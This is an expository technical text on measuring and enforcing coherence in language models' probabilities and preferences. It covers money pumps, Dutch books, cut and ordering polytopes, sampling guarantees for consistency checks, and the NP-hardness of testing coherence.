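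Gale's example is a rule that gives a purchase for every set of prices. According to *On Gale’s Contribution in Revealed Preference Theory* (2022), Gale showed that this rule satisfies the weak axiom and violates the strong one, but did not fully prove that no ranking could produce it. The paper provides three complete proofs. Peters (1994), in *WARP Does Not Imply SARP for More Than Two Commodities*, constructed examples for four or more goods.

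### Why two goods are special

Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, found the exact condition on prices under which the two axioms coincide. The condition applies to each day's prices divided by the agent's spending that day. For any three days, some weighted average of two days' prices must be either at least as high as the third day's price for every good, or no higher than it for any good.

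To see why this rules out a hidden cycle, suppose the agent reveals a preference for bundle 1 over bundle 2, bundle 2 over bundle 3, and bundle 3 over bundle 1, and that an average of the prices on days 2 and 3 is at least as high as the prices on day 1. The agent could afford bundle 3 on both day 2 and day 3, so it could afford it at the average prices, and therefore also on day 1. But it bought bundle 1 that day, so it chose bundle 1 over bundle 3 on day 1 and bundle 3 over bundle 1 on day 3, which is a conflict within a single pair. The proof is similar when the average is lower than the remaining day's prices, and Cherchye and colleagues extend the argument to longer cycles.

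With two goods, any three days meet the condition. On one of the days, the price of the first good is in the middle, and some weighted average of the other two days matches it. Only the second good's price can then differ, and it can differ in only one direction. With three goods, the other two prices can differ in opposite directions. In the fruit example, an equal average of days 2 and 3 matches day 1's apple price of 2, but its banana price is higher (2.5 against 1) and its cherry price is lower (1.5 against 3).

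This condition depends only on the budgets, so a developer can check it before asking a model any questions. Adding goods does not always make longer cycles possible. If the goods fall into two groups and prices within each group always change in proportion, the groups behave like two goods, and checking pairs of choices is again sufficient.

### The two-good test of GPT-3.5

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets of 100 points to divide between two goods. The pair was either two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for another person, or meat and tomatoes. They did 100 runs for each pair, each with 25 budgets at different prices.

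Each run's score was the largest fraction to which its budgets could be reduced so that no violation remained. A score of 1 means that the choices fit a ranking without any reduction. GPT-3.5 averaged between 0.997 and 0.999, depending on the goods, and between 81 and 95 of every 100 runs had no violation at all. The 347 people in a parallel experiment averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. Random choices would rarely pass the test, since 99.9% of simulated agents choosing at random violated the axiom.

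With two goods, however, the test could not find a cycle unless two choices conflicted. Chen and colleagues mention Rose's result. Their test used the *generalized axiom*, a version of the strong axiom that allows ties, and Cherchye and colleagues cite a 2006 proof by Banerjee and Murphy that Rose's result also holds for this version. A run without violations therefore shows that 300 pairs of choices are consistent, which is all there is to check with two goods. It is no evidence about how the model would choose among three or more goods. In the fruit example, any two purchases score 1 by this measure, but all three together score 0.5, because the cycle disappears only when each budget is cut from 2 to 1.

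Even agreement between pairs depended on how the choices were presented. When the researchers stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, GPT-3.5's average score for dividing money with another person fell from 0.997 to 0.698. When they offered 11 fixed combinations instead of a free choice, its average score for meat and tomatoes fell from 0.999 to 0.780. People's scores also fell, but by less.

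Chen and colleagues list using only two goods as a limitation of their study, and Andrews suggests that more violations may appear in richer settings. He also cites two later budget tests, by Wen (2025), who found that assigning a model a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert, made its choices less consistent, and by Seror (2024), who applied the method to moral preferences. How much any such test can show about long cycles depends on the number of goods and on whether their prices move independently.

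### An agent that sees the pump coming

A common objection to money pumps is that an agent would notice a long series of losing trades and refuse to continue. Gustafsson accepts this for the standard pump. Suppose an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A holds A and knows all the offers in advance. The trader will offer C for A, then B for C, and finally A for B plus a small payment. The agent can predict that it would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would leave it with A minus the payment. It prefers C, so it accepts the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C without paying.

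He replies by putting the payment first. The trader now offers to let the agent pay a cent to keep A and hear no more offers. If the agent declines, the trader offers B for A, and if it declines again, C for A. The agent knows that it would accept the last offer, because it prefers C to A. At the second offer it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus a cent, so the agent pays as long as its preference for A over B is worth more than a cent. It pays because it foresees the later offers, even though it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three.

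An earlier money pump against agents with foresight had to assume that the agent would still trust its own rationality after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz explain in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that their pump also avoids this assumption, because the rational choice for an agent with foresight always ends the offers.

A longer cycle does not give the agent more time to notice the pump, because the pump is over after one trade. For the ring of six, the trader first offers to let the agent pay to keep A. If the agent declines, the trader offers B, C, D, E and F in turn for A. Working backwards from the last offer, the agent compares only neighbours on the ring, so the pump works even if it has no preference between any other two options. The agent expects to end up with B if it declines the first offer, so with the graded preferences from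 the table, it would pay up to 4 cents to keep A.

The pump relies on the assumption that an agent decides at each point only by comparing the outcomes still open to it. An agent could escape by committing in advance to refuse every offer and keeping to that plan even when it later prefers to accept one, but Gustafsson argues against this defence as well. He also considers an agent that treats "A minus a cent, when I could have kept A" as a different outcome from "A minus a cent". He replies that if agents could draw such distinctions without limit, any sequence of choices would count as rational.

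If a language model handles each offer in a separate session, it has no information about later offers, so even the standard money pump would work against it. Foresight becomes relevant when a single session includes the whole series of offers. Gustafsson uses the pump to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, which requires only that the pump be possible. He does not claim that anyone is likely to meet a trader who would exploit them this way, or that cyclic preferences usually have bad effects.

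## How many joint constraints there are and how few a training set covers

No training run can check every small group of a model's answers. A list of 100,000 propositions contains about 5 × 10⁹ pairs, 1.67 × 10¹⁴ triples and 4.2 × 10¹⁸ groups of four. A billion different triples would be far more than any published experiment uses, but only 0.0006% of all the triples. Paleka and colleagues scored most of their forecasters on 5,000 groups of questions, 500 for each of their ten rules.

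Preference cycles are numerous even for short lists. To form a directed cycle among ten options, we choose k of them and arrange them in a ring, which can be done in (k − 1)! ways. The number of cycles with three or more steps is therefore

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(k-1)! = 1{,}112{,}028$$

These totals make the problem look harder than it is, because many of the checks are unnecessary. Most triples of propositions have no logical connection, so any three probabilities for them are coherent. If a model has compared all ten options without ties, any cycle in its preferences implies a cycle among three of the same options, so the developer needs to check only the 240 three-option cycles out of 1,112,028. If the model states its preferences in cents, the developer needs to check only the 36 triangles that include any one fixed option.

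### Facets of the coherent set

Each flat side, or *facet*, of the coherent set corresponds to one inequality that the others do not imply, so some incoherent answers violate only that inequality. A developer who leaves out even one of these inequalities therefore cannot rule out a Dutch book.

The coherent disagreement probabilities for n senators form the *cut polytope*. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and this one has a corner for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ cuts, or ways to divide the senators into two sides. Huber and Marić (2017) prove in *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* that any coherent set of disagreement probabilities fits a distribution in which each senator votes yes half the time. Therefore, asking about each senator separately and getting 0.5 each time gives no further information about whether the disagreement probabilities are coherent.

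Every group of three senators contributes four facets, the *triangle inequalities*. In three of them, as in Bell's inequality, one pair's disagreement probability is at most the sum of the other two. The fourth limits the sum of all three to 2. With three or four senators, there are no other facets. With five, there are 16 more. Deza and Laurent (1992), in *Applications of Cut Polyhedra*, give a general formula that includes them. Let dᵢⱼ be the probability that senators i and j disagree, give each senator i a weight bᵢ of +1 or −1, and let σ be the sum of the five weights. Then

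$$\sum_{i<j} b_i b_j d_{ij} \le \frac{\sigma^2-1}{4}$$

To see why, take any world and let t be the total weight of the senators who vote yes. The others have total weight σ − t, so the left side equals t(σ − t). Since t is a whole number and σ is odd, this product cannot exceed (σ² − 1)/4. If all the weights are +1, the sum of the ten disagreement probabilities is at most 6. Reversing the signs of all five weights gives the same inequality, so the 32 choices of weights produce 16 facets.

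A developer who added only the limit of 6 to the triangle inequalities would miss the other 15 constraints. For example, three senators sit on one committee and two on another. A model gives a probability of 0.6 that two members of the same committee will disagree, and 0.3 for members of different committees. All the triangle inequalities hold, so the probabilities for any four senators are coherent, and all ten probabilities sum to 4.2, which is below the limit of 6. But with weights of +1 for one committee and −1 for the other, the formula requires the four probabilities within committees to sum to no more than the six across committees, and the sums are 2.4 and 1.8. A bettor who sells tickets on the four pairs within committees and buys tickets on the six pairs across them makes at least 0.60, because in every world the tickets he buys pay at least as much as those he sells.

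The number of facets grows very quickly:

| Senators | Disagreement probabilities | Triangle inequalities | All facets | Kinds of facet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 56 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 | 80 | 368 | 3 |
| 7 | 21 | 140 | 116,764 | 11 |
| 8 | 28 | 224 | 217,093,472 | 147 |
| 9 | 36 | 336 | 12,246,651,158,320 | 164,506 |

Deza and Dutour Sikirić (2015) confirmed by computer that the list for eight senators is complete, in *Enumeration of the facets of cut polytopes over some highly symmetric graphs*. The figures for nine come from the *Cut polytope* page of SMAPO, an online library of polytopes at Heidelberg University. The page describes that list as "possibly complete". Two facets are of the same kind if relabelling the senators, or swapping yes and no for some of them, turns one into the other.

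Most of the facets involve all the senators at once. Facets for smaller groups remain facets when more senators join, so we can subtract them from the total to count the ones that involve everyone. For eight senators, that is 99.6% of the facets. A developer who made every group of seven fully coherent would have enforced only the remaining 0.4%.

These numbers also apply to more ordinary questions. A model asked for the probability of each of seven claims, and of each pair of claims both being true, gives 28 answers. We can represent each claim as a senator who votes yes if the claim is true, and add an eighth senator who always votes no. The probability of a claim is then the probability that its senator disagrees with the eighth, and the probability of two claims both being true follows from the disagreement probabilities. Deza and Laurent describe this one-to-one correspondence, which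 means that the set of coherent answers to the 28 questions also has 217,093,472 facets.

The rule for "and" in Paleka and colleagues' list is

$$\max(P(A)+P(B)-1,\,0) \le P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(P(A),P(B))$$

A pairwise consistency check consists of four inequalities, which are exactly the four facets for two claims and their conjunction. Applied to all 21 pairs among the seven claims, it covers 84 of the 217,093,472 facets for those claims and their pairwise conjunctions.

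### Finishing orders and choice frequencies

For rankings, the coherent set is the *linear ordering polytope*. Suppose several runners enter a race, and for each pair, a model gives the probability that one will finish ahead of the other. The worlds are the possible finishing orders, assuming no ties.

The linear ordering polytope also describes an agent whose preferences vary from one occasion to the next. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, consider an agent that draws a ranking at random each time someone asks it to compare two options. Its choice frequencies lie in the polytope, and any frequencies in the polytope could have come from such an agent. A language model that chooses apples over bananas in 70% of sessions and bananas in the rest can be coherent in this looser sense, although no single ranking fits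 all its answers.

For any three runners, the coherence condition is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) + P(B \text{ beats } C) + P(C \text{ beats } A) \le 2$$

because at most two of these results can occur together. The same limit applies to the cycle in the other direction. According to *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015), these triangle inequalities and the basic rules for pairs are sufficient for up to five options, but not for six.

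In a race between three married couples, a model's probabilities can pass every check on any five runners and still be incoherent for all six. Suppose the model gives probability 1 to each wife beating each of the other two husbands. It gives even odds between each wife and her own husband, between any two wives, and between any two husbands. If two husbands beat their own wives, the results form a cycle: the first husband beats his wife, she beats the second husband, he beats his wife, and she beats the first husband. So at most one husband can beat his own wife, and the three probabilities of a husband doing so should sum to no more than 1, but they sum to 1.5. A bettor can sell the model tickets that each pay 1 if a given result happens, charging 0.50 for each of these three results and 1 for each of the six certainties. He collects 7.50 and pays out at most 7.

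There are 40 facets for five runners and 910 for six. Only 70 of the 910 are basic or triangle inequalities. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021) lists 120 of the others as "3-fence" inequalities, the type that the model's answers about the couples violate. SMAPO's *Linear ordering polytope* gives 87,472 facets for seven options and 488,875,156 for eight, although nobody has proved that the list for eight is complete.

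Mathematicians have no general formula for the number of facets. *On 0-1 Polytopes with Many Facets* (2001) notes that the cut polytope lacks one. It also proves that some n-dimensional polytopes whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates have (cn/log n)^(n/4) facets, where c is a positive constant. This number grows faster than any exponential in n.

However, testing one set of answers does not require a list of facets. The linear program for the guaranteed profit can work directly with the worlds, and eight senators can split in only 128 ways. Davis-Stober and colleagues use a similar shortcut for rankings. They represent a ranking as a route through a network, and a distribution over rankings as a flow along the routes. If each step adds one option to those already ranked, eight options need 1,024 inequalities instead of nearly half a billion. The developer still has to collect all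 28 answers together. The number of splits also doubles with each additional senator, and the size of the network at least doubles with each additional option.

### Learning the rule instead of the cases

The strongest reason to be optimistic about training is that a model can satisfy constraints it was not trained on. If it learns to compute the probability of "not A" as 1 minus the probability of A, it will satisfy the negation rule for propositions absent from its training set. Likewise, a model that derived all its answers from one distribution over worlds would satisfy every facet without having trained on any.

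The table of facets partly supports this argument, because the 217,093,472 facets for eight senators belong to only 147 kinds. A model that learned each kind as a general pattern would have far less to learn. But nine senators have 164,506 kinds, so learning patterns one at a time would soon become impractical as the number of senators grows. The model would need a general method for keeping its answers coherent.

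Paleka and colleagues expect that a model would find it hard to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. To keep the cost of training down, they suggest drawing a few checks at random for each question. Variety does make trivial solutions harder. A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes seven of their ten rules exactly, including those for "and" and "or". It fails the rule for conditional probability, which requires

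P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. It also fails the version of this rule for three claims, and the rule that P(A or B) equals P(A) plus the probability that B is true and A is not. Passing all ten rules still leaves many incoherent answers possible, as the count for seven claims makes clear. Whether training on a limited list leads a model to a general method is a question for experiments, since the mathematics allows either outcome.

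### What a sample of checks can guarantee

Statistics does offer a guarantee about checks that the developer has not tried. Take a trained model and draw N new checks independently at random, from the same source as the training checks. Score each violation from 0 to 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{true average violation} \le \text{measured average} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

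With a million new checks and 99% confidence, the margin is about 0.0015. The margin does not depend on the number of possible checks, so a million is enough even if there are 10¹⁴ to choose from.

The simplest bound based on the training checks is much weaker because it must hold for every model that training could have produced. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ), where M is the number of possible models. For 1.5 billion 16-bit weights and a billion training checks, the margin would be about 2.9, which exceeds the largest possible violation of 1. Sharper bounds exist, but testing on new checks avoids the problem.

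Even a very good result on new checks applies only to checks from the same source. If the source produces groups of up to four senators, a model that gives every pair a disagreement probability of 0.65 has an average violation of zero, and the incoherence among five senators never appears. Filtering by topic also limits what the checks cover. To avoid odd combinations, such as a company's value given a country's rice harvest, Paleka and colleagues had a language model rate 2,000 combinations of questions for relevance, and kept the top 200 for each rule that needed more than one base question. A low score on these checks doesn't guarantee coherence on the discarded combinations, which a bettor can still use.

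The guarantee also concerns the average triple, while a bettor looks for the worst case and needs only one triple that fails. If a million random triples from the 100,000 propositions show no violation, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million triples fail. That bound still allows about 500 million failing triples.

A single reversed preference in a long ranking is even harder to find. If a model ranks 100,000 options consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first, a developer checking random triples would need about 1.7 billion tries on average to find a cycle. A billion random training triples would have a 55% chance of missing every cycle. A trader who knew about the reversed preference could use it in a money pump immediately.

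Dragonevskiy found a difference between averages and worst cases when measuring four language models. He planned to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit on a set of standard checks, each within a single question format, was below 0.05 for every model. All four medians were below 0.05, and the median for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was just 0.0001. Yet when Dragonevskiy compared that model's answers to the same question in two formats, one in Russian and one in English, 13% of the propositions gave a bettor a profit above 0.25 per unit staked, out of a maximum of 0.5.

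The failures were concentrated in certain topics. On checks of negations and paraphrases, the median profit was zero for questions about capital cities, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. The overall median was low partly because many of the standard checks are easy to pass with extreme answers, whether or not those answers are right. A developer looking only at the overall median would have concluded that there was little left to train. Dragonevskiy found the large profits after the planned analysis, so they show that a low median can hide large failures, but they are weaker evidence of how common this is.

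Paleka and colleagues suggest searching for bad cases by training against an adversary, a second agent that writes checks intended to make the model fail. The training checks then resemble the bets a bettor would choose, but failing to find a Dutch book does not prove that none exists.

### Small errors that add up

In practice, developers cannot require every check to hold exactly, because a model may answer 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues therefore count a check as failed only if its score on their logarithmic measure reaches 0.01. Answers of 50% for a claim and 60% for its negation are just enough to fail.

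The same threshold lets the answers to two paraphrases of a question differ by almost 0.1 when they are near 0.5. Across a chain of 17 paraphrases, the model's probability can rise from 0 to 1 without any neighbouring pair failing the check. A bettor who uses these probabilities as prices, buying a ticket on the claim at the first and selling one at the last, makes 0.5 per unit staked, the most anyone can make by betting on a single claim at two prices.

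Moving each answer closer to its neighbour's does not necessarily remove the drift along a chain of paraphrases. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. If a program moves each answer halfway towards the next, the first two become about 0.55 and 0.65, and the gap between them is as large as before. Comparing the answers to the first and last questions would reveal the problem, but the developer has to know that those questions mean the same thing.

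Errors in exchange rates multiply over a series of trades. Suppose a model quotes rates for swapping 100 goods, each within 0.5% of the goods' true relative value. If a trader swaps through all 100 goods and back to the first, and every error favours him, he ends up with 1.005¹⁰⁰, or about 1.65, times what he started with. A second round brings the total to 2.71 times.

There are 4,950 exchange rates between 100 goods. If each is wrong by 0.5% in a random direction, there is almost certainly a round trip through all 100 goods on which every error favours the trader, and the trader can choose that route. On a round trip fixed in advance, the errors would largely cancel, leaving a typical gain or loss of about 5%. An average over randomly chosen round trips would therefore greatly underestimate what a trader could earn.

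### Adams's theorem

Uncertainty adds up in logical arguments too, even if a model's answers are perfectly coherent. The *uncertainty* of a claim is 1 minus its probability. If a conclusion follows from a set of premises, its uncertainty is at most the sum of theirs, because whenever the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. Dragonevskiy attributes this theorem, usually named after Adams, to Patrick Suppes (1966) and Ernest Adams (1975).

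If a valid argument has ten premises, each with a probability of 0.99, its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. With a hundred such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, for example, each ticket has a probability of 0.99 of losing, but the conclusion that they all lose has probability zero because one ticket must win. Someone who accepts each premise because it is nearly certain, and then reasons correctly, will reach a false conclusion.

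Dragonevskiy extends the theorem to a model that may break the rule slightly at each step. Let q₀ be the probability of the starting claim and qₙ that of the conclusion after n steps. Each step uses the previous claim and up to m additional premises, each with uncertainty of at most ε, and the model's answer may fall below the coherent minimum by up to δ. Then

$$1-q_n \le (1-q_0) + n(m\varepsilon+\delta)$$

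If an argument starts from a claim with probability 1 and takes 20 steps, each adding one premise with probability 0.99, a coherent model must give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.80. If the check on each step allows an error of 0.01, the model can give the conclusion a probability as low as 0.60 and still pass every check. A bettor can then make a Dutch book against the model by trading on the starting claim, the added premises and the conclusion.

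Dragonevskiy also argues that too much confidence in a conclusion exposes a model to a Dutch book. This is true only if the model's other answers limit how probable the conclusion can be, as when the conclusion is the conjunction of the premises. Adams's theorem gives a minimum for the conclusion's probability but no maximum. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to "it rained last night" and 1 to "if it rained last night, the street is wet". The theorem guarantees only 0.5 for "the street is wet", but the model can coherently be certain of it, perhaps because a cleaning lorry has just passed. So a high probability at the end of a long chain of reasoning may be unjustified without being incoherent.

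### Total loss and profit per unit staked

How serious these accumulated errors are depends on how we measure the loss. Suppose exactly one of 100 outcomes will occur, and a model gives each a probability of 0.015 instead of a coherent 0.01. Each probability is only 0.005 too high, but together they sum to 1.5. If a bettor sells the model a ticket on each outcome, priced at the model's probability and paying 1 if that outcome occurs, the bettor collects 1.50, pays out 1, and keeps 0.50.

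The bettor has to sell 100 tickets to do this, so his profit per unit staked is only 0.005. This equals the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent assignment, in line with the formula for the guaranteed profit. If every answer is within 0.005 of a single coherent assignment, no bettor can be sure of more than 0.005 per unit staked, however many questions he uses. His total profit can still grow without limit as the number of questions grows. With 100,000 exclusive outcomes, each priced 0.005 too high, the tickets would sell for 501 in total and pay out only 1.

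The trader in the ring of 100 goods is in a similar position. His holding grows by 65%, but he trades all of it 100 times, so his gain is about 0.5% of the total amount traded.

In the chain of paraphrases, by contrast, each check shows only a small violation, but the answers are far from any coherent assignment. Each pair of neighbours differs by less than 0.1, but the first answer is 0 and the last is 1. A coherent assignment gives all the paraphrases the same probability, so at least one answer must move by 0.5 or more. A developer who wants to limit the profit per unit staked therefore needs to know how far the answers are from a coherent assignment, and cannot infer this from small violations on the local checks.

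The total matters more if the size of each bet is fixed. An agent that used the model's prices to buy full insurance against each of the 100 outcomes would pay 1.50 for policies that could only pay out 1 in total, even though the error in each price is small.

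## Why enforcing global consistency is computationally hard

The linear program for the guaranteed profit can test answers for coherence without a list of facets, but it needs a list of worlds. For 100 unrelated yes/no questions, that list has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) entries. Some kinds of question allow a shortcut, but most computer scientists doubt that any shortcut works for every set of questions, because testing coherence is at least as hard as a standard hard problem in their field.

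### Certainty about every clause

A *clause* joins simple claims, or their negations, with "or". The *satisfiability problem* asks whether all the clauses on a list can be true together. Two senators, X and Y, are enough for a list where they cannot:

- X votes yes or Y votes yes
- X votes yes or Y votes no
- X votes no or Y votes yes
- X votes no or Y votes no

The two senators can vote in four ways, and each way makes exactly one of the clauses false.

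Suppose a model gives probability 1 to every clause in a list. If a distribution fits these answers, every clause is true in every world with positive probability, so each of those worlds makes the whole list true. Conversely, if some world makes the whole list true, the distribution that gives that world probability 1 fits the answers. The answers are therefore coherent exactly when the list is satisfiable. *A Geometric Presentation of Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2010) gives this argument and calls its conclusion well known.

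For the list about X and Y, a bettor sells the model all four tickets at a price of 1 each and pays out on three of them, guaranteeing a profit of 0.25 per unit staked. Any three of the clauses can be true together, so checking only three answers cannot reveal the inconsistency.

A fast general test for coherence would also be a fast general test for satisfiability. Here "fast" means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the list. Satisfiability is *NP-complete*, so a fast test for it would give a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a test, and most researchers expect that none exists, but this remains an open question, known as whether P equals NP.

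The same argument applies to training penalties. Suppose a penalty, like the guaranteed profit G, is zero exactly when a model's answers are coherent. A developer could then test whether any list of clauses is satisfiable by assigning probability 1 to every clause and checking whether the penalty is zero. So unless P equals NP, no such penalty can be computed quickly for every set of questions.

### Short proofs of coherence

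If a set of answers is coherent, there is always a short proof of it. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) showed that coherent answers to n questions fit a distribution over at most n + 1 worlds. For the 28 answers about seven claims and their pairs, 29 of the 128 worlds are enough, and for 100 unrelated questions, 101 of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ worlds are.

To see why, suppose a distribution fits the answers but uses more than n + 1 worlds. Its probabilities satisfy n + 1 equations, one for each answer and one that makes the total 1. Because there are more worlds than equations, we can shift probability among the worlds without breaking any equation. We shift until one world's probability reaches zero, drop that world, and repeat until n + 1 remain.

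Anyone given this list of worlds and their probabilities can quickly check that it yields the stated answers. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also showed that the probabilities never need too many digits to write down. Coherence can therefore be verified quickly when such a list is supplied, and together with the argument about clauses, this makes testing coherence NP-complete. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives the same limit on the number of worlds for answers that only bound a probability, such as "at least 0.6".

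Some incoherent sets of answers probably have no short, quickly checkable proof of their incoherence. If every incoherent set had one, NP would equal co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have such proofs, and most researchers doubt that. A Dutch book can be written down briefly, but confirming it means showing that the bettor profits in every world.

### Colouring a map with single claims and pairs

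Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that testing coherence is NP-complete even for simple questions, where each clause joins at most two claims. There is a fast way to test whether such clauses are satisfiable, but that only covers the case where every probability is 1.

Their proof uses the problem of colouring a map in red, green and blue so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour, which is itself NP-complete in general. (They state it for any network of points and links.) Suppose a model answers as follows:

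- Each country is red with probability 1/3, green with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 1/3.
- The probability that a country has two particular colours at once is 0.
- The probability that two neighbours are both red is 0, and the same holds for green and for blue.

A map of 50 countries with 120 borders gives 660 answers, each involving at most two claims about colours. These answers always pass a pairwise check, because two claims with a probability of 1/3 each can be mutually exclusive.

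If the answers are coherent, no country has more than one colour in any world with positive probability. The three probabilities for each country sum to 1, so each country has one colour on average, and must therefore have exactly one in every such world. Neighbours never match, so each of these worlds is a valid colouring. Conversely, replacing red with green, green with blue and blue with red turns a valid colouring into a second one, and repeating the change gives a third. Choosing one of the three at random yields all 660 answers. So the answers are coherent exactly when the map has a valid colouring.

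In this example, the model is not asked about most pairs of claims. Asking about the unlinked pairs exposed the fault in the contradictory rings of senators, but doing the same here does not make coherence easy to test. Pitowsky (1991), in *Correlation polytopes*, proved that testing coherence is NP-complete even when the model has given a probability for each claim and for each pair of claims being true together. These probabilities translate one-to-one into disagreement probabilities for senators, so testing membership in the cut polytope is also NP-complete.

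Pitowsky's result also explains why nobody has found a usable general description of the facets. Any incoherent answers violate at least one facet, so if every facet had a short proof that it was a facet, a violated facet and its proof would together be a short proof of incoherence, and NP would equal co-NP. Pitowsky proposed a description of all the facets, but noted that it would imply NP equals co-NP and was therefore probably false. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) argues that, unless P equals NP, no list of linear constraints of polynomial length can guarantee coherence once the answers include pairs. This argument assumes that a program can write out the list quickly.

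Even if a model's existing answers are coherent, it can be hard to find an answer to a new question that is coherent with them. Suppose three claims have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. By a rule that goes back to Boole, the probability that at least one of them is true can be anything from 0.5, the largest of the three, to 1, their sum. Probabilities for the pairs narrow this range. If no two claims can be true together, the only coherent answer is 1. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, proved that finding either end of the range is hard in general, even if the probabilities for the single claims and pairs are coherent. The calculation is simple if the model has given a probability for every combination of claims, but 100 claims have about 10³⁰ combinations.

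### A ladder of bettors

Checking only groups of at most k answers is equivalent to facing a weaker bettor, one who can bet on at most k propositions at a time. De Finetti's theorem applies to each group separately, so this bettor has a sure profit exactly when some group of k or fewer answers is incoherent. Let Gₖ be the most that he can guarantee per unit staked. It equals the largest distance between any such group of answers and the nearest coherent assignment for that group, and

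$$G_2 \le G_3 \le \dots \le G_n = G$$

since a bettor who may use more propositions can still place all the smaller bets. For the ten candidates at 0.09, every step up to G₉ is zero and G₁₀ is 0.01.

Dragonevskiy calls this result a ladder, although his bettors may use only groups that fall under a listed rule.

For any fixed k, a developer can compute Gₖ in polynomial time, because a list of n propositions has at most nᵏ groups of size k and the linear program for each group involves at most 2ᵏ worlds. The computation can still take very long, since 1,000 propositions have about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten.

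The developer must also know which worlds are possible for each small group, which can itself be hard to work out. A single proposition could be "all 5,000 clauses in this contract can hold together", and deciding whether it can be true is the satisfiability problem again. Dragonevskiy avoids this in training by generating questions from templates whose possible worlds he already knows.

Producing coherent answers can be much easier than testing answers that already exist. Dragonevskiy's conclusion from the hardness of the full problem, that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some rung of the ladder, is therefore too strong. For example, a program could toss a coin for each of 100 senators, record the results as a world, and do this a thousand times. It could then answer any question about a claim with the share of those worlds in which the claim is true. Its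 answers would all fit one distribution, and each would take little time to compute.

The difficulty returns when the answers have to satisfy fixed constraints. If the program must assign probability 1 to each clause in a long list, it has to find worlds in which all the clauses are true, which is a satisfiability problem. Finding the smallest change that makes a model's answers coherent is hard for the same reason, because the size of that change is zero exactly when the answers are already coherent.

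Dragonevskiy also uses the ladder to predict that training against bettors at level k should carry over to new groups of the same kind, but not to level k + 1. He tests this experimentally.

### Talks and rooms

Small checks can miss an inconsistency whether or not P equals NP. Suppose five talks take place at the same time in four rooms, and for each of the ten pairs of talks, a model gives probability 1 to the claim that the two are in different rooms. At least two talks must share a room, so the ten claims cannot all be true. But any nine of them can be true together, because the two talks in the remaining claim can share a room while the other three have one each.

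He and colleagues use this construction, with N items and N − 1 labels, to prove that pairwise checks cannot guarantee consistency. With N talks and N − 1 rooms, any group of claims that leaves out at least one of the N(N − 1)/2 is consistent, so checks on groups of any fixed size miss the contradiction when N is large enough. A bettor who sells the model a ticket on every claim, as with the contradictory rings, is guaranteed a profit of 0.1 per unit staked with five talks, and less with more talks.

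Contradictions are equally hard to detect in the same paper's rings of yes/no variables. A ring is contradictory exactly when an odd number of its claims are "different", so changing one claim from "equal" to "different" makes a consistent ring contradictory or a contradictory ring consistent. A check that omits even one claim therefore gives no information about whether the ring is consistent. He and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin (2024), who showed that transformers, the networks behind language models, have difficulty modeling functions of this kind robustly. He and colleagues caution that the result does not directly limit a language model used as a judge of consistency.

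Small checks miss the contradictions in both examples, but an ordinary program given all the claims can find them easily. It can count the talks and the rooms, or count the differences around the ring. The same is true of the large networks in which a model is certain that linked senators disagree, even though a bettor can make close to 0.5 per unit staked against it. A program can assign the first senator to one side, that senator's neighbours to the other, and so on until two linked senators end up on the same side.

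### Random clauses

Random clauses produce a large incoherence that small checks miss and no known method detects quickly. Suppose a model gives probability 1 to each of cn random clauses about n senators, where c is the number of clauses per senator. Each clause names three different senators at random, and a coin flip for each senator decides between "votes yes" and "votes no", as in "X votes yes, or Y votes no, or Z votes no".

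To find the bettor's profit, fix any one world. A clause is false in it only if all three of its parts are false, which has a probability of 1/8, so about 7/8 of the clauses are true. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that more than 7/8 + ε of them are true is at most e^(−2ε²cn). There are 2ⁿ worlds, so the chance that this happens in any of them is at most

$$2^n e^{-2\varepsilon^2 cn}$$

If c is above (ln 2)/(2ε²), this shrinks towards zero as n grows. A bettor who sells the model a ticket on every clause then pays out on at most 7/8 + ε of them in any world, so he keeps at least 1/8 − ε per unit staked.

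He cannot guarantee a profit of more than 1/8. If every senator votes by coin toss, each clause is true with probability 7/8, so lowering every answer by 1/8 makes the answers coherent. The guaranteed profit therefore approaches 1/8 as the number of clauses per senator increases.

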